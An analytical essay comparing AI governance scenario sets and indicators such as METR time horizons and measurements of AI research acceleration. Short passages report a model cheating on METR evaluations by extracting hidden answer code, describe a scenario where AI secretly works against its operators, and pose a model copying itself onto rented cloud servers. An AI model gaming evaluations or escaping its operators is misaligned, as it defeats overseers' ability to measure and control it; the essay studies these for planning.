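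The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, set out four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In one, governments regulate companies lightly. In another, the United States runs a national project to build the most advanced AI before its rivals. In a third, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In the last, which MIRI prefers, countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then halt it together.

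| Set | Purpose | What the scenarios differ on | Number | Place of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | Test policies and inform a summit | Five uncertainties | 5 | No new UK policy |
| UK, 2026 | Give all departments a shared baseline | Six uncertainties | 5 | No new UK policy |
| OECD | Show the range of possible capabilities | Capability | 4, with 8 variants | One possible cause of faster or slower progress |
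| Centre for Future Generations | Prepare European policymakers | Pace of progress and the response to it | 5, with 2 endings each | Part of the stories |
| RAND | Explore shifts in world power | Centralisation and who gains | 8 | Part of the stories |
| MIRI | Compare ways to avoid extinction | Government strategy | 4 | The scenarios are policies |

The British and OECD sets all look to 2030, and the newer British one adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario.

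### Plausibility and consistency

The OECD set does best on plausibility. For every scenario, Hobbs and colleagues explain how it could come about, list reasons for and against, and name a historical precedent. The precedents include passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960, and antibiotics, where discovery slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. Aircraft met a sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound, and nobody has shown that AI faces a similar barrier. The set still meets the plausibility criterion because a sceptic can see which step of the reasoning to dispute.

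Of the OECD scenarios, "Stalls" has the weakest numbers. Its software marker for mid-2030 is 4 hours, but according to the Government Office for Science, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had already measured about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence in October 2025. The two figures may come from different sets of tasks, which would make them less comparable, but that alone probably doesn't explain a threefold gap. Progress could still stop at any time, so the scenario remains useful for testing policies if planners raise its marker.

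Even the slowest scenarios in the British set bring substantial improvement, so the set no longer includes a plateau at today's level, which the OECD had judged plausible four months earlier. A department with large contracts for AI services might want to add the OECD's plateau scenario, because a sudden halt in progress would affect those contracts in ways that Slow Burn doesn't cover.

Agreement between the two sets is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were not developed fully independently. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is listed among the experts who advised on or reviewed the British set. An official from Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped write the British set, was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD. Both teams also used METR's measurements.

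The British scenarios come with a table of how each uncertainty tends to affect the others, which makes their internal consistency easier to check. In the table, higher capability, security and adoption all tend to increase labour displacement. Augmented Growth scores 3 on capability, 5 on security and 4 on adoption, yet only 2 on displacement. In the scenario, this is because law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power together keep people involved in most tasks. That is a credible picture of 2030, but it is less stable than the other scenarios, and the British authors warn that the legal and social restraints may weaken in the following decade.

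### Futures that the British set leaves out

In the 2026 scores, adoption is at least 4 whenever capability is 3 or more, so no scenario describes a future in which AI becomes very capable and people mostly refuse to use it. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could produce such a future. The set also has no scenario in which the most capable systems are open, because distribution scores above 3 only in Open Frontier, where progress has slowed.

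One scenario in the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI, covered both. It scored 5 for capability, 5 for access and 2 for use. Officials merged it into Take-Off because it overlapped with Knife's Edge, but Take-Off kept neither the openness nor the low use. On the 2023 scores, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Knife's Edge were the second most distant pair in the set. They overlapped in theme, since both were about AI that its operators cannot control.

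These omissions matter for particular decisions. A ministry that plans to spend heavily on helping small firms adopt AI needs a scenario in which AI works well but the firms still don't want it. A regulator considering limits on open models needs one in which those models are at their most powerful.

### Whether the scenarios bear on a decision

The British scenarios can distinguish between policies that the OECD scenarios cannot. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but wages rise in one, while half of displaced workers find no new job in the other. An official can test a retraining scheme against both. With the OECD scenarios, the official would first have to work out how each level of capability affects employment, and colleagues might reach different answers.

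Leaving out favourable futures, as the office did in 2023, makes cautious policies look better than they are. If every scenario goes badly, a rule that delays AI in hospitals seldom appears to do harm. The Augmented Growth scenario corrects this because AI improves diagnosis and treatment in it, so a delay would deprive patients of those improvements.

However, Augmented Growth does not quite keep to the rule against including UK policy. It relies on safety standards agreed by allies, among them the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. A minister deciding whether to sign such an agreement cannot use the scenario to test the decision, because in the scenario Britain has apparently already signed. Rewriting it so that the other allies agree the standards without Britain would solve the problem.

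The same issue is more pronounced in MIRI's set, because a national AI project is something the United States can choose but Belgium cannot control.

### Whether users can tell the scenarios apart

Adding up the gaps between two British scenarios' scores gives an estimate of how far apart they are. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair, with gaps of 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 0 points, a total of 8. The next closest pairs are Slow Burn with Open Frontier and Slow Burn with Augmented Growth, each 9 points apart. Slow Burn is farthest from Take-Off, at 17 points. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are still the closest pair if the gaps are squared before they are added, which gives large gaps more weight. The same is true if Slow Burn's score for distribution is changed from 3 to 2, the figure in an annex to the 2026 scenarios.

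The closest pair, Take-Off and Transformation Economy, are nearly the same scenario for an employment ministry. In both, the workforce changes suddenly from 2029, entry-level recruitment collapses, and only half of the people replaced find new jobs. The main difference is that the overall economy grows fast in Take-Off and slowly in Transformation Economy. For a security ministry, the two scenarios are extremely different, because AI generally does what its operators intend in one and secretly works against them in the other. The total of 8 points doesn't reflect this difference because a point of security counts the same as a point of adoption.

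The 2026 set is a little more spread out than the 2023 set. Its closest pair is 8 points apart out of a possible 24 (33%), while the closest pairs in the 2023 set were 5 points apart out of a possible 20 (25%).

Most of the names are short and suggestive, but "Transformation Economy" is worse than the name it replaced, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", which described what happened. Many readers will probably remember "Transformation Economy" as the good future and have to look up which scenario involves mass unemployment.

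A new event can also be hard to match to a single scenario. If open models catch up further with closed ones, that would fit Open Frontier, but the gap also narrows in Slow Burn and, partially, in Augmented Growth. Few readers asked to place this event would correctly answer that it fits all three.

The OECD's scenario names are the easiest to remember because they form a sequence, but that sequence is also the set's main weakness. No ability gets a lower score as readers move from "Stalls" to "Accelerates", so the four main scenarios lie along one scale, the pattern that Wack and Wilson warned against. Users may be drawn to the middle scenarios, "Slows" and "Continues", because these matched the levels that the OECD's experts expected for 2030. The eight variants help, because a future with capable software and clumsy robots is not simply more or less advanced than the neighbouring scenarios.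 Few readers will remember all twelve descriptions, but they can learn the four main ones and look up the rest.

RAND presents eight futures, more than the usually recommended three to five, so the set is better suited to analysts with time to study it than to a minister with only a few hours.

The UK Government Office for Science asked members of the public about its 2023 scenarios, which few scenario teams do. It reports that participants found the risks easy to imagine and the opportunities harder to grasp. It also describes the exercise as small and hurried. None of the scenarios was favourable, so the finding may partly reflect what participants were given to read.

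### What an indicator could tell apart

The British authors state that their scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and they expect the real future to combine elements of several or to move from one to another. This is not a problem for stress testing. If a policy has to survive both mass unemployment and the wide availability of open models, planners can test it against each separately without deciding which scenario will happen.

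Scenarios that can both be true at once are a problem for indicators, because a sign can hardly count as evidence for one over the other. Suppose that in 2029 officials score the world 3 for capability, 4 for distribution, 3 for security, 4 for adoption, 3 for displacement and 2 for cooperation. The nearest scenario is Open Frontier, 5 points away, followed by Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, both 7 points away. But Open Frontier describes a world where AI progress has slowed, which hasn't happened in this example. Officials who concluded that Open Frontier had arrived would prepare for the wrong level of capability.

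Officials could avoid this by tracking the six uncertainties separately. The possible values of each uncertainty do exclude one another, since a country can't score both 2 and 4 for adoption in the same year. The scenarios could then be used only for stress tests.

In the final chapter of the British set, the Government Office for Science asks policymakers how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure, but it supplies no indicators. Elsewhere it suggests that the scenarios can provide early warnings, but they can't do so until someone lists the signs to watch for, sets trigger values and assigns people to monitor them.

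The stories do contain some possible measures. One is the lag between closed models and open models of equal capability, which is currently about three months and is around 18 months in Transformation Economy. If it widened to a year, that would count against Open Frontier. Another is the share of firms using AI, which was about one in four in Britain in 2026 and is around half in Augmented Growth. This share does little to distinguish Transformation Economy from Take-Off, because most firms use AI in both.

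Timing is a greater difficulty. Progress falters only after 2028 in both slow scenarios, and the decisive capabilities arrive from 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Read literally, the scenarios may look much alike on capability for the next two years and then separate shortly before their horizon. A stock market fall in 2028 wouldn't show which scenario was unfolding either, since it happens in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

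Capability defines the OECD scenarios and can be measured, so it serves as a built-in indicator. At a given date, the software horizon cannot be both 4 hours and 24 days. In the table of markers, software, websites and the simulated robot arm have a different value in every scenario, but driving and hard mathematics do not distinguish "Continues" from "Accelerates".

Even the good markers take a long time to distinguish the scenarios. If the first doubling takes seven months in each case, the second comes after about 13 months in "Accelerates", 14 in "Continues" and 16 in "Slows". No test of AI is precise enough to tell those apart. The fourth doubling comes after about 24, 28 and 43 months respectively, so by then a slowdown should be clear, but an acceleration could still be mistaken for "Continues".

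Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% speed-up per doubling in their "Accelerates" scenario relatively arbitrary. They show that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant. A government that used the scenario set for early warning would have to decide which of these paths to watch for.

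A capability marker also gives no information about the other uncertainties in the British scenarios. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, so even a perfect measurement of what AI can do would not show whether unemployment was about to rise.

### What departments have done with the scenarios

The British office reports that departments have used its scenarios widely to stress test policies. In the one case it describes in detail, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the framework to examine its own plans, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check whether the results were credible and complete. The department looked at each scenario's effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equality. The office recommends this kind of tailoring, which answers the complaint that a general set is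 too vague to use.

But the department treated advanced AI as certain and used only three of the five scenarios, dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It reasoned that the important question was how the health system would use such AI, not whether it would exist. Dutch planners made a similar choice when they kept only the high-growth scenarios for the Randstad. A hospital that cuts recruitment because it expects capable AI is at risk if one of the omitted scenarios occurs, and it could test its plan against Slow Burn in an afternoon.

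The case study describes the department's method but does not name a decision that changed because of the scenarios. It shows that the department used the scenarios, but not whether they improved any policy.

### How long a set stays current

The Government Office for Science dated its first scenario set January 2024, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. The public version was current for less than 14 months, although departments could use it before publication. The replacement came about two and a half years after the summit. The office had warned in the first edition that parts might soon become dated.

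Officials who reviewed the five uncertainties in 2026 decided that these still covered the main questions about AI, but they completely rewrote the evidence and the stories. This suggests that a planner can keep the framework for several years but should expect to rewrite the scenarios much sooner.

Some of the changes were corrections, so they aren't evidence that the set had become outdated. In 2023, AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 3 for use. Officials raised this to 5 because AI can't replace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it, which was just as true in 2023. They also cut the safety score of the scenario that became Take-Off from 4 to 1, partly to match its story better. A stricter consistency check might have caught both problems.

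Other changes are hard to interpret. A capability score of 1 now describes better AI than it did in 2023, and the office doesn't explain every new score. Transformation Economy scores one point lower than its predecessor on both capability and security, but the list of changes mentions neither drop. Someone who had tested a policy on the old set could not tell from the scores alone whether to repeat the test.

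One office's decision to replace its scenarios can't establish how long AI scenarios last in general, because the timing also depends on staff, budgets and ministers' interest. The OECD's "Stalls" marker seems to have been out of date on the day it appeared, while the same paper's list of uncertainties may hold for years. Planners could therefore check each scenario separately, perhaps every six months, to see whether AI development has already gone beyond what the scenario describes for 2030. The check takes an hour or two and would show which scenario to rewrite first.

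## Indicators for telling AI trajectories apart

Officials need measurable indicators to check whether AI has advanced beyond a scenario. RAND's 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists five areas to watch and the dispute each could help settle. The last column of the table applies that list to the OECD scenarios, whose names are in quotation marks, and to the British ones.

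| Area | What to watch | Question it bears on | Scenarios it could separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests where memorised answers don't help | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? | "Stalls" from "Continues" |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Could AI speed up its own development? | "Continues" from "Accelerates" |
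| Economic use | Productivity, and how deeply firms adopt AI | How far does economic change lag behind capability? | Slow Burn from Augmented Growth |
| Computing power and investment | Cost of training runs, and whether bigger ones still bring better models | Do returns diminish at extreme scale? | "Slows" from "Continues" |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of hacking, biological work and autonomous operation | Has knowledge become an ability to act? | Open Frontier from Slow Burn, if open models do well |

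RAND intends the list for regular assessment and is wary of attaching automatic responses to it.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes three warning signs: AI can automate much of research and development, work autonomously over long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. The signs came from a September 2025 meeting on advanced AI at the US Capitol, which the Federation, a policy research group, helped organize for about 80 people from government, industry and research. Participants preferred such signs to benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, because a system can score highly without being able to do anything strategically important. But the paper gives no test or threshold for any of the three signs, so two officials could watch the same system and disagree about whether a sign had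 appeared.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon comes closest to quantifying long-range autonomy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

1. Skilled people attempt each task. Its length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times.
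2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The best systems had a horizon of around 110 minutes in early 2025 and about 12 hours in February 2026. These figures don't measure how long a system can run without supervision, since AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

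Most of the tasks involve software, and the human completion times come from people who were new to the project. A system with an eight-hour horizon can therefore do roughly what a new contractor does in a day, provided the task is self-contained and a computer can check the answer.

Planners can use the horizon to distinguish the four OECD scenarios if they can tell how fast it is growing. The next table starts from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026.

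| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| 7 months | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 12 months | 24 hours | 48 hours |

After a year, the fastest path is two and a half times as high as the middle one, which sounds like plenty. But one published interval for a leading model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5. The gap between the 4-month and 7-month paths after *t* months is:

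gap = 2 to the power (*t* ÷ 4 − *t* ÷ 7)

The 4-month and 7-month paths take about 25 months to differ by a factor of 6.5, the 4-month and 12-month paths about 16 months, and the 7-month and 12-month paths about 45 months. If a government waited 25 months to be sure and parliament then took 18 months to pass a law, it would pass in September 2029, shortly before the horizon year of both scenario sets.

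This is only a rough bound, because a trend fitted to many models is tighter than the estimate for any one of them. Averaging nine independent readings taken at the same time would shrink the interval to a factor of about 1.9, and the two faster paths would differ by that much after eight months. But the readings aren't independent, because every model attempts the same tasks. Some shared errors don't affect the doubling time. For example, if METR overestimated every task's length by half, all the horizons would be too long by the same proportion.

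### Where the time horizon fails

METR warns that the task suite behind these figures can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Even a horizon that doubled once a year would have grown from 12 hours to 16 by July 2026. On all three paths, the best systems would therefore have passed the reliable range within five months, long before anyone could have told the paths apart.

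Errors near the top of the range also affect the trend. METR (2026) estimated in March that uncertainty about how long tasks take people may inflate the 50% time horizons of the most capable models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Because the inflation is greatest for the newest models, it would make recent growth look faster than it was.

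Cheating causes a larger problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts. The 4-month and 7-month paths would take about three and a half years to diverge by the same ratio.

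METR released an update in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Exponential growth continued on some abilities, but the models did worse on work that needed judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

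A single horizon would hide that difference, so planners might do better to track two, one for work that a computer can check and one for work that people have to judge. If the first kept rising while the second stayed flat, the future would resemble one of the OECD's uneven variants more than any of its four main scenarios.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the reliable part of the chart is misleading. He uses AI companies' internal data on tasks their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the systems handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

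A constant gap of that kind would matter to an employer deciding what to delegate, but the chart could still separate trajectories, because 16 minutes can double every four months just as 12 hours can. Naam's claim that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the chart between June and October is therefore more serious. But it covers only a few months at one company, and staff may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would keep success rates down.

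### Composite indices and worn-out tests

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When models approach full marks on one benchmark, a harder one can take over without interrupting the series. The index can separate much the same scenarios as the time horizon and covers more kinds of work.

The index's weakness is its scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI has units with that property. A rise of ten points might be a bigger improvement at one end of the index than at the other, so a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on the choice of scale.

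Naam reports that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used this ratio to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But his estimate relies on METR's earlier measurements, so it isn't independent evidence of fast progress.

The latest readings measure how quickly scores are rising. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index. METR examined it and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Bot Mutiny's blog summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. With models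 from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

For a government watching the whole industry, 1.4 is the more relevant number. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, in which case the frontier accelerated less than Anthropic did. At 1.1, the bottom of the range, "Accelerates" would be barely distinguishable from "Continues".

Individual benchmarks quickly lose their usefulness. RAND describes MMLU, a set of expert-level questions on 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguishes between them. Scores may have risen partly because models saw the questions in training.

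Scores also depend on the software around a model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with software suited to that model, and 62.7% with the standard software. A trigger set at 90% would have gone off with the first result but not the second, so a trigger has to specify the software as well as the score.

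Researchers replace saturated tests with harder ones. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November, introduced a benchmark that covers 11 fields, from chip design to law. The best model scored 12%, which leaves plenty of room for later models to improve. But a new benchmark has no past scores, so it will take some time to show whether progress is speeding up. Researchers can shorten the wait by running older models on it.

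### How much AI speeds up AI research

RAND considers the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. It is also one of the federation's warning signs. It is directly relevant to telling "Continues" from "Accelerates", and it could appear before better models reach the public. RAND suggests reviewing plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

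It is hard for outsiders to measure how fast companies are improving their models because only the companies have the data. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal figures and about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

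The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. If that were accurate and nothing else limited the work, the models should have been improving far more than twice as fast. Either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or other steps, such as waiting for experiments to finish, slow the work. Staff surveys may still show a trend, but planners shouldn't treat them as a measure of research speed.

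The cause is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not explain the change. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be partly right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without training larger models any sooner. The acceleration should fade when budgets stop growing if spending is the main cause, but it could continue if AI is.

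Outsiders cannot settle this because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. His reason is serious, since publishing details of how to speed up AI development could cause the acceleration that the indicator is meant to warn of. A government could avoid this problem by letting its own cleared inspectors see the full figures.

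The wording of a company's statement can matter a great deal when a reading is close to a trigger. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR saw the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

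Tests of released models are easier to check, but they come later and reveal less. Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. METR tested it on five tasks and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included recent internal models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

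### Compute, dangerous capabilities and jobs

RAND rates trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals, meaning they are consistent and come from independent evidence. It rates the pattern that larger training runs produce better models as medium, and forecasts of economic impact as low. But a robust signal doesn't necessarily help distinguish between scenarios. For example, the largest training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion in early 2026, and in most scenarios those costs would keep rising for a while.

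Compute is a more informative indicator when tracked together with capability. If companies spent ten times as much on a training run and got a much smaller improvement than before, that would be evidence for "Slows". So would a sharp fall in investment. The growth of training compute alone would not have revealed the change at Anthropic, if METR is right that compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

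AI companies, government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and independent groups run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a system can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. These tests are more useful for showing when a government needs stronger security than for telling slow progress from fast. RAND wrote in early 2026 that models had broad knowledge but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone. Within months, AI agents had driven several high-profile hacking incidents, so an official still relying on that description would have been badly out of date.

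An incident is also a poor early warning, because some of the harm has already happened. RAND therefore wants testers to have access before release. A model's success in a test doesn't guarantee that an attack would succeed in the real world, where defenders respond and materials are hard to get. The federation's participants also suggested watching for increased bioweapons activity, which would be evidence that people were trying to use the capability.

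Adoption and labour data, which come mainly from statistical offices and surveys of firms, are the only indicators here that could separate Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. If firms recruit fewer junior staff while output keeps growing, that would point to Transformation Economy. If output falls too, the cause might be an ordinary recession. RAND found no effect of AI yet on national productivity figures at the start of 2026.

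Employment figures arrive late, however. RAND thinks governments can adjust labour policy as they see the effects of disruption if it takes years, but adds that unemployment insurance and retraining need years of preparation. In two of the British scenarios, recruitment collapses too suddenly for that. A ministry could prepare the legislation now and use job figures only to decide when to start paying.

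### Reading several signals together

These measures have many flaws, but RAND argues that planners can learn more from several imperfect signals than from any single one. Suppose a government puts the chance of fast progress at 30%, and three independent signs are each twice as likely in a fast path as in a slow one. Seeing one sign raises the chance to 46%, and seeing all three raises it to 77%.

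The time horizon, Epoch's index and most benchmarks are not independent, because they use similar tasks and a company can tune its models to all of them. Company data on real work, measurements of research speed and national job figures come from different people and methods, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence.

Disagreement can be informative too, because the British scenarios combine capability with its effects. Officials could look for patterns like these.

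| Time horizon | Speed of AI research | Firms and jobs | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows | Little change | Cautious adoption, few job losses | Slow Burn |
| Growth slows | Little change | Wider adoption, often of open models | Open Frontier |
| Keeps growing | Moderately faster | Wide adoption, few job losses | Augmented Growth |
| Keeps growing | Moderately faster | Wide adoption, junior recruitment falls | Transformation Economy |
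| Growth speeds up | Much faster | Wide adoption, junior recruitment falls | Take-Off |

The late-2026 readings fit the first two rows badly but don't rule out either scenario, because progress in both slows only after 2028. They are clearer evidence against the OECD's "Stalls" scenario, because the best systems had already passed its software marker for 2030.

### AI 2027 as a test case

Most scenarios avoid exact dates and figures, so readers can't measure how far reality has departed from them. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes many that readers can check against what happens. It forecasts that by late 2026 AI will complete software tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take a person more than a year.

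In early 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the story's pace, while most descriptive predictions were on schedule. If everything continued at 65%, events the story places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

The authors graded their own work, and someone else might have chosen or weighted the quantities differently. But they had published their predictions beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results, and any reader can repeat the grading. In late 2025, according to RAND, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. A storyline with dates can therefore help its authors notice when to revise their forecasts.

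The grading shows less about the most important part of the *AI 2027* story, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes much faster. A year at 65% of the expected pace could come before such a loop or before a long period of steady growth. The projected date of 2029 assumes that events keep to 65% of the story's pace, but a year without the loop can't show whether they would do so once it started.

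By November 2026, two commentators had compared *AI 2027* with newer evidence and reached opposite conclusions about its pace. Mowshowitz judged that METR's finding at Anthropic put reality several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculated that the original scenario overestimated the length of tasks AI could do in real work by a factor of more than a hundred. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz was checking research speed and Naam was checking task length.

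Naam's figure is better evidence against using the forecast to plan a workforce than against the forecast itself, because the forecast used METR's kind of task and its authors had expected real work to be harder for AI. Forecasters could prevent some of these arguments by stating beforehand which quantities the later events in a forecast depend on and how to measure them. In *AI 2027*, the most important of these quantities is how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders can currently measure only with a company's permission.

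## Whether the method transfers to governing advanced AI

Planners developed scenarios and indicators for wars, oil markets and rivers. Anyone who wants to govern advanced AI with them has to accept six premises:

1. Probabilities cannot settle the choice between policies.
2. A few scenarios cover the futures that matter.
3. A set stays current long enough to use.
4. Indicators give notice in time.
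5. Institutions act on the signal.
6. The future is largely outside the planner's control.

A government that distrusts its indicators, or its own ability to respond to them, can still use the method to stress-test a policy against several scenarios. But it can't count on switching plans later, so it needs a policy that works without advance warning.

### Whether probabilities can settle the choice

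Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on the question asked. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is the time firms would need to put the machines to use, but rewording a single question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

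Even a good forecast wouldn't be enough to choose a policy, because a security official and an investor may agree on the odds and still disagree about which risks are worth taking.

However, planners who reject probabilities have trouble deciding how much to spend. A common argument is that governments should prepare for early AGI because being unprepared would be disastrous, while preparing too soon only wastes some money. RAND points out that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution. The argument also ignores losses that are hard to see, such as research that nobody started because of a badly designed rule. To decide how much precaution is enough, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely early AGI is.

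A rough probability is often enough to choose a policy. In the earlier example of three AI policies, building capacity was the best choice whether an official put the chance of acceleration at 20% or 45%. RAND thinks forecasters could help more by answering conditional questions, such as how the forecast date would change if governments limited investment. A minister can't tell from a 20% forecast alone whether a policy would make the event more or less likely.

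Forecasting therefore complements scenarios but can't replace them yet, because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and people who forecast next year's test scores well may do poorly on vaguer events decades away.

### Whether a few scenarios are enough

AI abilities develop unevenly, which makes it hard to cover the possible futures with a few scenarios. RAND notes that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%. Two futures that look alike in a scenario table could therefore become dangerous years apart.

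A government may not need to describe every such world, because different futures can require the same preparations. Mengesha and colleagues ask what would happen if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials don't have to know whether unemployment will be high at the time to work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and who has the legal power to make the cloud company switch off the machines.

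Mengesha and colleagues also compared their crisis scenarios with the five British scenarios for 2030. They judged that every crisis could occur in at least two of the five, although most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. This was a first attempt by a small team, but it suggests a sensible division of work, in which planners use a few broad scenarios to describe the economy and politics and a longer list of specific crises to test the emergency services. Five scenarios are probably enough for the first task but too few for the second.

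### Whether a set stays current long enough

The British government replaced its first public scenario set after less than 14 months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). If sets keep going out of date at the British rate, officials who start drafting such a law with one set will be using their third by the time it passes. CFG also worries that a law passed too early can commit institutions to rules that don't suit the way AI develops.

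Legislators can avoid some of this by putting only the slow-changing parts into law. An act could give a regulator the power to inspect AI companies and stop dangerous work, and let it update the test scores that trigger an inspection. RAND also lists investments that don't depend on any particular set of scenarios, including technical experts in government, the capacity to test AI systems, and forums for international talks. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, or came from a different technology.

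But building that capacity also takes time, and RAND concedes that many of its proposed preparations would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. A planner who takes those timelines seriously should begin with what can be done in months, such as naming the official who would take charge in an emergency.

### Whether indicators give notice in time

Anthropic has far more data about its own research than any government, but it still noticed a change late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October 2026, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

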